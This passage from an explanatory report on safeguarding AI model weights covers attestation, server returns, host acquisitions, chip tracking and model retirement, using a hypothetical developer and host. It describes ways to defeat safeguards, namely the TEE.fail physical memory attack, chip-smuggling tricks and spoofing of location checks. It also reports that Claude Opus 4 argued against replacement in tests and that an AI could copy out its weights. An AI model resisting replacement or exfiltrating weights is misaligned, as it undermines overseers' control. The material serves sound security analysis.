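6. The server recovers Heron's key inside the protected memory, decrypts the weights there and passes them to the GPUs over an encrypted connection.

The combined hash works much like the chain in Corrie's access log. If m(n) is the value after the server loads its nth piece of software, then

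m(n) = H(m(n − 1), H(software n)).

If a Stonebridge administrator adds a small program that saves the decrypted weights to a disk, the final value changes and no longer matches the one on Corrie's list, so the key server does not send the key. The administrator also cannot replay an attestation from last week, because it would contain the wrong random number.

The procedure also improves the copy register. A server must request the key from Corrie every time it restarts, even if Stonebridge has moved its disks to another machine. If Corrie has 44 servers on its list and a 45th requests the key, Corrie learns about an unlisted copy before anyone can use it.

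### What attestation proves and assumes

A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip started the approved software and that the key will go to that software, but not that the software is safe. If Corrie's program had a bug that let a customer download the weights, it would still produce the right hash. Corrie also has to approve a new hash after every update, and an engineer in a hurry might approve a version that nobody has checked.

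An attestation also does not show how many copies of the encrypted files exist. Stonebridge could copy every disk in the 44 servers without loading Heron, and Corrie would receive no request for the key. Those copies are harmless only while the key remains secret.

Corrie also has to trust the chip makers. A thief who stole a maker's signing keys could forge attestations for machines with no protection, and a flaw in a chip's design could expose its memory. A developer that uses several kinds of chip has to decide whether to trust each one. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA.

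Physical access is a more immediate problem, because the host controls the building. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker could make work on an unprotected NVIDIA GPU look protected. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their technology is designed to stop.

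An attacker would need time alone with an open server, so Corrie can reduce the risk with locked cages, cameras and a rule that one of its own staff must attend repairs. Stonebridge should also record each time someone opens a machine. An ordinary attestation does not prove where the server is, so a technician who took the server to a private workshop might still get a valid result.

The protection appears to slow processing only modestly. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran language models on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs with and without it. The protected GPUs processed 4% to 8% less text in the same time, and the loss shrank as they handled more text at once. At those rates, Corrie would need 46 to 48 servers to do the work of 44, which means two to four more copies of Heron. The slowdown could be greater in practice because Heron is too large for one GPU, and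 encrypting the traffic between GPUs adds work.

### Returning rented machines

A host may want its machines back years before a contract ends. SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic run to 2029, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that either company could leave with 90 days' notice. Elon Musk said SpaceX wanted to be able to reclaim the capacity if its own needs grew, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*.

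The companies later changed these terms. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that the earliest exit had moved from November 2026 to April 2027 for one agreement and the end of May for the other. A register should include the current end date and notice period for each machine, because a plan based on SpaceX's June prospectus would have been months out of date.

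Ninety days is a short time to clear a site as large as Colossus 1. If each server had eight GPUs, the site's 220,000 GPUs would fill 27,500 servers, and Anthropic would have to clear more than 300 a day.

Suppose Corrie returns 12 of its 44 servers to Stonebridge. It stops making new copies on them, moves their customers to the other 32 and shuts them down. It has to shut them down before changing the keys, because a server that has already loaded Heron can keep running it after Corrie revokes the key.

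Corrie then instructs its key server to refuse requests from the 12 machines and destroys their data keys. The encrypted files on their disks are now unreadable unless someone saved a key elsewhere. This step requires a separate data key for each machine, because destroying a key shared by all 44 would also make the files unreadable on the 32 that Corrie still uses.

Stonebridge should still wipe the disks to an agreed standard, in case a program left an unencrypted temporary file or someone kept an old key. It also needs to delete any snapshots (saved images of a disk) and backups that its storage system made automatically. Corrie may not know these exist, so the contract should require Stonebridge to search for them.

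The two companies can then compare their records by serial number. Suppose Corrie's register lists 48 disks in the 12 servers, but Stonebridge's maintenance records list 51. Three disks may have failed during the lease, and Stonebridge's technicians may have replaced them, put two in a storeroom and returned one to its manufacturer under warranty. A failed disk may still contain readable data, so Corrie has to trace all three, and it may have to rely on the encryption alone to protect the data on the one that left the building. In future, it could pay Stonebridge a little more to keep failed disks on site until both companies have witnessed their destruction.

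Corrie should also collect Stonebridge's entry, repair and deletion logs before the contract ends. Hosts usually delete old logs on a schedule, and Stonebridge would have little reason to search for them a year after its customer left.

A lease can also end in a dispute. If Corrie missed a payment and Stonebridge closed its accounts, Corrie could no longer log in to wipe anything. It could still refuse to release the key when a server restarted, which is a good reason not to leave the only copy of the key with the host. A developer that had delivered its model to a cloud service could not do this, because the cloud company would hold the keys and would have to delete the weights itself. The developer's contract should require a certificate listing the copies in each region, including backups.

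IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has begun to lease chips directly and place them in data centres that other companies operate for it. Under such an arrangement, the chip owner might reclaim its hardware years before the data centre contract ends. The operator could remove the servers on time but leave the weights on a separate storage system, so the register needs an end date for the storage as well as the chips.

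### When the host changes owner

A host can also change owners while it holds other companies' files. On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for about $12.93 billion. The platform has more than 3 million models, and more than 200,000 companies use it to find, test, adapt or run AI.

Anyone can download the public models, so the purchase makes little difference to their custody. But Hugging Face also offers private storage, where a company can keep a model it has not released. If the deal closes, those files can stay on the same disks with the same administrators. A customer's register would still correctly list Hugging Face as the custodian, but it would not show that Hugging Face belongs to a company that sells chips and develops models. Listing the custodian's parent company as well would fill that gap.

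The change matters most to NVIDIA's competitors. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) reports that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm were all investors in Hugging Face. If a rival chip maker had an unreleased model in private storage there, the model would be on a competitor's systems once the deal closed, even though the chip maker had not sold, licensed or moved it.

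*Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026) reports that NVIDIA promised to keep the platform open and not to require developers to use its hardware. Neither promise limits who may read private files, so customers would have to look to their contracts for such limits. A customer could encrypt its files before uploading them and keep the key, but Hugging Face could then only store the model, not run it.

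The announcement at least gave customers some warning. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* notes that the purchase needed regulatory approval. While approval was pending, customers could list their private files, delete those they no longer needed and ask whether NVIDIA's staff would get administrator accounts. NVIDIA also set aside $1 billion in shares to persuade Hugging Face's employees to stay, which may help with custody because they know how the platform stores and backs up its files.

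Some hosts don't announce their sale in advance, so Corrie's contract with Stonebridge should require notice of any change of ownership. It should also allow Corrie to remove its weights and receive a deletion certificate before the new owner's staff get access.

### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

A developer has much less control once its weights are on a government's isolated network. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), the US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, announced it would install OpenAI's newest reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* said the company would work with Microsoft, which has its own licence to OpenAI's models, and deploy o1 or another model from the same series.

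The laboratory received o3. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published in April 2026, reports that an OpenAI representative brought the weights to the laboratory in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. Vox's reporter visited eight months after the delivery, and the laboratory's own announcements do not mention briefcases. But carrying the files by hand would make sense because, according to Vox, the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet.

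The date the weights entered a classified network is less certain. According to Vox, scientists used o3 for many kinds of research until August, when Los Alamos National Laboratory moved Venado to a secure network for weapons work. The laboratory announced on 28 August that Venado was running o3 after moving to a classified network "earlier this year", which could mean any month from January to August. A copy register should record the exact day, because the move can change who may inspect the machine even if nobody touches the files.

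The isolation probably protects o3 well against theft. A hacker cannot reach the weights over the internet, and the site has guards and strict rules on what people carry in and out. But the same barriers keep OpenAI from seeing what happens to its model. Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share Venado, and OpenAI cannot monitor their use or check whether an administrator has made a backup. Los Alamos also planned to open two more supercomputers for AI, Mission and Vision, in summer 2026. If it copied o3 to either one, OpenAI would know only if the laboratory told it.

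Custody of the weights could pass to another organisation without any change to the computer. The US Department of Energy oversees Los Alamos, but a private company, Triad National Security, manages it under contract. If the department chose a different contractor, the new company would become responsible for the machine and the weights on it. OpenAI's records should therefore name both the department and the contractor.

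Los Alamos will also have to replace Venado, possibly between 2027 and 2029, because the machine dates from 2024 and supercomputers there now last about three to five years, according to Vox. Storage from a classified system normally cannot go back to an outside company, because it may contain secrets. The laboratory would therefore have to destroy the disks itself, and OpenAI would have to accept the laboratory's certificate of destruction or send someone with a security clearance to watch.

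A developer in this position can still ask the laboratory to report the number of copies every three months and to give notice before moving the model to another machine. The laboratory could also send OpenAI the latest hash from its access log, just as Corrie can send its own to an auditor. In a dispute, an inspector with a clearance could check the full log against those hashes inside the laboratory. The developer needs to agree all this before it delivers the weights, because afterwards it has no key to withhold.

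## Tracking the chips through sale, lease and resale

OpenAI has no way to count the copies of o3 at Los Alamos, but an inspector with access to the building could count Venado's chips. Chips are easier to track than weights because nobody can duplicate them, so the bookkeeping that nuclear plants use for uranium works for them too. A chip record can show who had a machine on a given date, and therefore whom an investigator should ask, but not which files the machine contains.

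### One server from factory to scrap

Stonebridge's server 17 stores copy H-017 of Heron. Suppose the server contains eight GPUs, each with its own serial number. A chip plant made the GPUs on silicon wafers, and other plants cut up the wafers and packaged the chips. A server maker installed them, and a distributor sold the finished machine to Stonebridge, which rents it to Corrie. In a few years Stonebridge will sell it second-hand, and eventually a recycler will shred it. The table shows the records an investigator could expect to find at each stage.

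| Stage | Usual records | Likely gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory and packaging plant | Production counts, serial numbers | Chips lost between the two plants |
| Server maker | List matching the eight GPUs to the server | Later repairs |
| Distributor | Invoice, shipping papers, any export licence | Whether the named buyer is the real one |
| Data centre | Delivery receipt, rack position | Moves that nobody entered |
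| Tenant | Rental contract, bills, Corrie's copy register | Corrie's own customers |
| Lender | Loan agreement, public notice of the lender's claim | Serial numbers, in the public notice |
| Second-hand buyer | Bill of sale | Anyone the buyer sells to |
| Recycler | Certificate of destruction | Serial numbers, if the certificate gives only a weight |

Each organisation keeps records for its own purposes, and nobody has to combine them. The records probably get worse as the server ages. A distributor counts new GPUs carefully because each one costs tens of thousands of dollars, whereas a recycler may receive old ones by the pallet.

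Even a careful company can lose track of a GPU during repairs. If one of the GPUs fails, Stonebridge might send it back under warranty and install a replacement. Server 17 keeps its serial number, but the failed GPU could be refurbished and end up in another country. A good record therefore has an entry for each GPU that lists the server as its current location.

Corrie can link this record to its own copy register, which already includes the serial number of server 17. If Stonebridge has to give notice before selling the machine, Corrie can then make sure that H-017 is gone first.

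### Loans secured on chips

Cloud companies often borrow money to buy chips and offer the chips as security. CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion this way in 2023. Suppose Stonebridge borrows from Penrose, an invented bank, against the 352 GPUs in the 44 servers that run Heron. Stonebridge keeps the machines, and Penrose files a public notice of its claim.

The Uniform Commercial Code, a set of commercial laws that US states have adopted with small variations, allows the notice to describe the security as broadly as "all equipment". Other lenders can learn from such a notice that Penrose has a claim, but an investigator could not use it to find server 17. The loan agreement could be much more useful, because Penrose can demand a list of serial numbers and locations, a promise not to move the machines without its consent, and the right to inspect them. Penrose would lose money if the GPUs disappeared,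 so it has reason to check. But the agreement is private, and Penrose has no reason to update the list after Stonebridge repays the loan.

If Stonebridge stops paying, Penrose can repossess the servers without a court order, provided it does so peacefully and Stonebridge hasn't already filed for bankruptcy, which would trigger an automatic stay. Penrose might then leave the servers in their racks and hire another company to run them, which would change their custodian but not their location. It might move them to a warehouse, where they would be switched off and unable to report their location. Or it might auction the servers, which it had recorded as a single entry in its books, in ten lots to ten buyers, some of them dealers.

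Repossession does not usually make the lender the owner. Stonebridge would still own the servers until Penrose sold them, even if they were in Penrose's warehouse. A single "owner" field would be misleading in the weeks before the sale, so a register needs separate fields for the owner, the current holder and any lender with a claim.

The highest bidder may also be abroad. Penrose would then be exporting advanced chips and might need a licence, even if it had never exported anything before.

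Although Corrie owes Penrose nothing, it could lose access to all 44 servers while their disks still hold encrypted copies of Heron. Before renting the servers, Corrie could ask Penrose to agree to let it erase the weights before anyone moves the machines. If Penrose refused, Corrie would have to rely on keeping the decryption keys from whoever took the disks.

### Shavit's chip directory

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a directory of who owns each specialised AI chip, as part of a system that would let governments check that nobody is training a large model in breach of agreed rules. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a trace of the weights they were processing, and the chips' owners would keep training records that explained the traces. The directory is meant to stop developers from evading these checks by using chips that inspectors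 don't know about.

The count would start at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so governments could plausibly monitor every plant. Chips would travel securely between the plants that make and package them, and if any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. When a chip reached the company that would use it, the directory would link the chip's unique number to that company. Owners would then report resales and damage. If an owner claimed to have lost a large number of chips, governments could investigate.

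Inspectors would test the directory by choosing chips at random and asking their owners to produce them. A matching serial number shows that the owner has not secretly resold the chip. Inspectors would also read the saved traces and look for signs of tampering. Owners who do not want inspectors in their data centres could remove the storage and send the chips to a neutral site, so an inspection need not give anyone else custody of the weights.

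Shavit acknowledges that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023. Many of these chips lack the security features the plan needs, and governments may be unable to find some of them. The plan also does not cover trained weights, which people could copy undetectably and run on consumer hardware. The plan helps find machines that can train a frontier model, but someone who already has the weights needs far fewer chips to run one.

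### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors do not have to see every chip. If a fraction f of the chips in a directory is missing and an inspector checks n at random, the probability that the sample includes none of the missing ones is

(1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 0.99^300, or about 5%, chance of including none of the missing ones. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of discovering that something is wrong. The table shows the sample needed for the same chance when other fractions are missing.

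| Share of chips missing | Sample for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

Unless a fleet is small, its size hardly affects how many chips an inspector must check to notice that 1% are missing. A sample of 300 works about as well for a million chips as for 10,000. But 1% of a million is 10,000 chips, enough to fill a data centre. To have the same chance of noticing 100 missing chips in a fleet of a million, the inspector would have to check about 30,000. For Stonebridge's 352 GPUs, it would be simpler to count them all.

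An inspector should choose individual chips at random, even if that means opening many more machines. Checking all eight GPUs in each of 38 servers would save time and cover 304 GPUs, slightly more than the individual sample. But if a smuggler removed whole servers, the inspector would have made only 38 random choices, and the chance of missing the diversion would rise from 5% to about 68% (0.99^38).

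The formula also assumes that the owner cannot prepare for the visit. If Stonebridge had a week's notice, it could borrow GPUs from another site to fill the gaps, unless the inspector asked for specific serial numbers on arrival. A chip that never entered the directory cannot appear in the sample, which is why the count at the factories is important.

Shavit's own calculation is about catching a forbidden training run, so it also allows for the chance that a chip used in the run saved no trace. Under the plan, each chip would save a trace about every ten days on average, giving it a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. In a world with 10 million AI chips, inspectors would need about 6,000 samples a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run slightly above the 10^26 threshold. For a run the size of GPT-3, a much smaller model from 2020, they would need 2.4 million samples a year,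 because fewer chips would have taken part.

### What smuggling cases show about papers and site visits

An inspection is only useful if the inspector sees the real chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The defendants allegedly staged dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act*. If the allegations are true, the dummy servers could have passed a count, and their labels might have matched the invoices. To detect such tricks, the inspector has to choose which machines to open, switch them on and read the number stored in each chip, preferably as part of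 a signed attestation.

Prosecutors have brought at least two other cases recently. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in November 2025 they charged three Chinese nationals with smuggling chips through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 they accused two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million, according to the Washington Examiner piece. At about $283,000 each, the price is closer to that of an eight-GPU server than a single chip. If the 600 were servers, the plot would have involved 4,800 GPUs. A directory has to specify whether it counts chips or servers, because confusing the two could make its totals wrong by a factor of eight.

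Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The paperwork may be accurate until the chips reach the shell company, but holding the last recorded owner responsible achieves little if that owner no longer exists. Sellers could reduce the risk by asking for proof that a buyer has a data centre with enough power to run the chips, and by visiting the data centre a few months after delivery.

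Even an honest count of chips cannot show whether they are still there months later. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's sites and counted every unit, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). In December 2025 Nvidia promised to visit the sites again, but in November 2026 it declined to say whether it had done so.

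### Estimating a chip's location from signal delay

Between visits, an inspector can check a chip's approximate location over the internet. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a signed message that proves its identity. The server measures how long this takes. Because a signal cannot exceed a certain speed, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

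maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be in Malaysia. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km from Singapore.

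A slow reply proves much less. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 2,500 km of the landmark. That range includes part of southern China, but the chip could still be in Malaysia on a congested network. The inspector would have to repeat the test or use a closer landmark. Using several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

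An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer, because the signal can't travel faster than light. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fibre, so a cautious inspector would assume that a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 km away. The test also relies on the chip's signing key staying secret. If a smuggler extracted the key, a cheap computer in Malaysia could reply in place of a GPU in Shenzhen.

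The test cannot show who is using the chip. The landmark measures the distance to the chip, not to its user, so the reply from a GPU in Malaysia takes the same time whether a Chinese or a Malaysian company is renting it. Some Chinese AI companies already rent chips in overseas data centres instead of buying them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The US rule on remote access that took effect in November 2026 addresses this through licences, which depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are.

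A quick reply also does not show who owns the chip, which weights it is running or which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. A chip that is switched off does not reply, and it could be broken, in a lender's warehouse or on its way to a smuggler.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported AI chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval lawmakers needed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, as they have every year for the past half-century. As of November, the Trump administration had not endorsed the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

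Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025, and it has since changed. The original text (U.S. Senate, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It also required export licence holders to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been the target of tampering.

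The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft from that July, extended the deadline to a year and accepted several kinds of proof, including on-site audits, inventories, certificates from US companies that control the chips, and signal-delay tests. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on FastDemocracy, a bill tracker. Eastland reports that the version for the defence bill calls for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so a company might be able to comply by counting its chips.

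Both 2025 texts would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current end-user of each exported chip, and require licence holders to supply the information. This would be the closest thing in US law to Shavit's directory. But the wording is "may", so Commerce could decide not to keep the record. Lawmakers could have changed these terms since 2025.

The record would have gaps even if Commerce kept it. If Stonebridge sold server 17 to another American company, the sale would not appear, because the Act covers exports and transfers abroad. The record would name the end-user but not necessarily the owner or a lender with a claim on the chips, so after a repossession it could still name a company that no longer had them. Smugglers would not report anything, although an honest supplier might notice and report that chips had gone missing.

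### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025 as a mainly voluntary tool for managing data centres, could already provide some of this information. In early November 2026, Infobae reported that Southeast Asian cloud companies would have to enrol their chips to be official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to its products. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the US. The tool then covered more than 100,000 processors, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling*. SpaceX's Colossus 1 alone has more than twice that many GPUs.

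World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that customers install a small program on their servers, which collects information about the GPUs and sends it to a cloud platform Nvidia manages. Customers can then produce evidence of a chip's identity and location for a government audit. The chips have no built-in GPS or remote off switch.

By default, the customer does not have to share the location with Nvidia or the US government, according to Infobae. The tool can therefore help an operator prove where its chips are, but it may not alert anyone if a dishonest operator moves them. An operator could also remove the program or switch off the server. Nvidia plans to keep checking customers' sites in person but has not disclosed how it will enforce the rules or punish violations, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

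### Objections on cost, privacy and security

Nvidia now requires some of its own customers to use a tracking tool. This greatly weakens an earlier objection by Nvidia and other companies in an industry group that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia had also told Representative Bill Foster privately that the Act's tracking requirements were feasible, according to a Newsroom America summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. Fleet Intelligence shows that honest operators can report their chips' locations, but not yet that the method can catch a determined smuggler.

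The government's share of the cost would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the version the House committee approved would require $12 million in spending between 2026 and 2031. Chipmakers and their customers would also have costs. Software checks are cheap to repeat, while site visits need trained people and travel. Shavit assumes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so a sample of 300 would take less than four months. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues in *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) that tracking would make the existing export controls more effective. The Senate text suggests that better tracking could also benefit the industry by allowing larger shipments to friendly countries.

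A list of chip locations and users would be useful to competitors and thieves because it would reveal where companies keep their computing capacity and who rents it. A government could limit this privacy risk by asking only whether a chip is in an approved country, and by keeping its serial number separate from the customer's name. But it would need the full details to investigate a missing chip, so it would still have to store them securely.

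The most serious objection to a tracking mechanism is that it could create a security flaw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* compares the Act to the Clipper chip, a US government project of the 1990s that gave officials a way into encrypted phone calls. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the chip, and only one commercial phone used it. The center also doubts that location checks would work reliably on a large scale.

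A location check is less intrusive than the Clipper chip because it needs only a signed reply, not access to a customer's data. The July 2025 House draft stated that the Act did not direct Commerce to require kill switches or location hardware on the chips. The comparison would be fairer if Commerce later required a way to disable smuggled chips, which the original Senate text required it to study. A hacker who gained control of that mechanism could shut down legitimate data centres. Even the current tracking programs run on servers that may hold a developer's weights, so Corrie should review any program Stonebridge installs and limit what it can read and send.

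## Retiring a model by keeping it or deleting it

Corrie can review the programs on Stonebridge's servers for as long as it runs Heron there. Eventually it will replace Heron with a newer model and have to decide what to do with the 49 copies.

### Withdrawal, archiving and destruction

A developer withdraws a model by ending customers' access to it, archives it by keeping its weights in storage, and destroys it by making every copy of the weights unreadable. Withdrawing a model does not require any change to its files. Haggstrom recounts in *On model weight preservation* that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after a public outcry. OpenAI could do this because it still had the weights.

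A "retired" model may also still be in use. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to developers who ask for it, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. So the word "retired" in a copy register would not show whether the weights were still on working servers. The table uses more precise terms for Heron.

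| Stage | Copies | Can customers use Heron? | Can Corrie bring it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In service | 49 | Yes | Not needed |
| Withdrawn | 49 | No | Yes, quickly |
| Archived | 2 | No | Yes, after copying it to new servers |
| Destroyed | 0 | No | No; retraining would produce different weights |

The withdrawn stage is probably the riskiest. There are as many copies as before, but Heron no longer earns money and its engineers have moved on to the next model. Corrie should set a deadline for reducing the 49 copies to two. Before then, it has to find replacements for the hospital version and the one inside its accounting software, or those copies will still exist after the deadline.

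### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those it deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives four reasons, including that some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and that researchers still have much to learn from old models. Anthropic also considers it possible, though speculative, that models have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

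The remaining reason to keep a retired model's weights is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means but behaved harmfully when the test left it no other option. Anthropic hopes models will find retirement less threatening if it keeps their weights. It also interviews each model before retirement and keeps the transcript with the weights, but does not promise to act on any preferences the model expresses.

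Anthropic says it cannot keep every model in service because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models. Storing the weights is much cheaper, so Anthropic describes its promise to keep them as a small first step. The Decoder reports that Anthropic repeats the promise in Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI developers. OpenAI reversed course on GPT-4o because customers were unhappy, and the reversal included no promise about the weights. A developer may keep its old models for years without promising to, but outsiders then have no stated policy to hold it to.

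Anthropic's promise does not cover what a successor would have to do. If somebody bought Anthropic's shares, the company and its promise would still exist, though the new owner could change the policy. If Anthropic merged into another company and ceased to exist, the minimum period would end. It would also end if Anthropic closed after becoming insolvent, in which case a trustee might sell or abandon the weights.

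An asset sale could conflict with Anthropic's published commitment. A buyer that wanted to be the only holder of an old Claude model would expect Anthropic to delete its own copies, which the commitment forbids. Anthropic could refuse to sell on those terms, or make the buyer promise to preserve the model, but the commitment does not require it to obtain that promise.

A developer could choose a successor archive in advance, such as a national library or a government laboratory, and prepay it to store the weights. Paying would be easy, but finding an archive that could protect frontier weights from a determined thief would be much harder.

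### The case for deleting a dangerous model

Haggstrom accepts that the four reasons make a considerable case for preservation, but argues that Anthropic should not have made the promise. He imagines that a developer finds, after release, that its model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Even if the developer switches the model off immediately, someone could steal the archived weights, or an AI system could copy them out. If the danger were severe enough, keeping the weights would be reckless. Anthropic's commitment has no exception for this case.

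He also rejects the safety argument. If a developer has to adopt a policy to avoid provoking its own model, he writes, it should never have deployed that model. The objection is fair for future models, but it doesn't help a developer that has already deployed such a model. Anthropic also sees preservation as a supplement to training its models to respond better to retirement.

Preserving a dangerous model has some benefits too. Researchers could study how it acquired the ability that the developer's tests missed. If a patient claimed in 2029 that Heron had given harmful advice in 2026, an expert could test the exact version involved. The most reliable fingerprint tests also need the original weights, so a developer that destroys them may be unable to recognise a model built from a stolen copy.

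An archived model is much easier to protect than one in service, because nobody needs to decrypt the weights or connect the disks to a network. Guarding the archive still costs more than storing it. If one of Corrie's engineers, at an assumed $300,000 a year, spent a tenth of their time on it, that would cost $30,000 a year, compared with a few hundred dollars for storage. A second retired model would add little to the cost, but a single break-in could then expose both.

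Corrie could answer much of Haggstrom's objection by splitting the archive's key into three shares, any two of which open the files. In an emergency, two share-holders could make the archive unreadable within minutes by destroying their shares, provided nobody had kept the whole key. A reader who commented on Haggstrom's essay proposed another compromise, in which safety researchers study the dangerous model at an isolated site until a fixed date, when it is permanently deleted. Both arrangements are better than an unconditional promise because the developer can still change its mind if the danger grows.

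### When the EU Code stops protecting an archive

Under the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory's security duties last until the weights are public or "securely deleted". If Corrie had signed, withdrawing Heron from service would not end its duties. An archived model could in principle need protection for decades.

The exemption for models less capable than at least one open-weight model may apply much sooner. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best private ones. If that gap holds, even a model that was the world's best at release would lose the Code's protection a little more than four months later.

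Most models stay in service longer than that. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it about 22 months later. If a new model had the same lifespan and the lag stayed at four months, the model would become exempt about 18 months before it reached the archive. The security commitment would cover the archive only if the lag exceeded 22 months.

The calculation is uncertain because the commitment does not specify how to compare two models' capabilities. An old model might do worse than an open-weight one on most tests but still be better at finding software vulnerabilities. Corrie could argue that Heron was exempt because it was weaker overall, while the AI Office could reply that the open-weight model must at least match Heron in every dangerous area. The AI Office's reading makes more sense for a security rule, and it could extend the protection by years.

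The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. But old weights can contain traces of personal data or trade secrets. If Corrie built Heron's successor from the same weights, a thief could use the old model to look for weaknesses the two models share.

Under the Code, signatories that update a model's documentation must keep the earlier versions until ten years after the model went on the market. A developer could therefore have to keep an old model's documentation long after the Code stops requiring it to protect the weights.

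### What provision 13.2 leaves out

The UK government's voluntary code has a separate rule for retirement. Under provision 13.2, a developer or system operator that decommissions a model must involve the data custodians and "securely delete applicable data and configuration details". ETSI has the same requirement in provision 5.5.1-2, and neither provision mentions weights.

Weights are data in the ordinary sense, and the heading of this part of both documents refers to "data and model disposal". However, the provision itself does not name models, although the drafters did name them in the provision just before it, on transfers of ownership. A company that deleted its customer records and settings but left the weights in a folder could therefore claim to have complied.

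The wording could also make preservation less useful. The configuration details might include the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. If Corrie archived the weights but deleted the prompt, the expert testing Heron in 2029 might get different answers from those the patient saw. Corrie can probably rely on the word "applicable" to keep the settings with the archive. It should record that decision and its reason, because an auditor might read the provision more strictly.

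### Finding and erasing the copies

To retire Heron, Corrie keeps the master copy and the backup and deletes the other 47 copies. It also has to look for checkpoints saved during training. A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model, but its file hashes are different, so an engineer who searches only for Heron's hashes will not find it.

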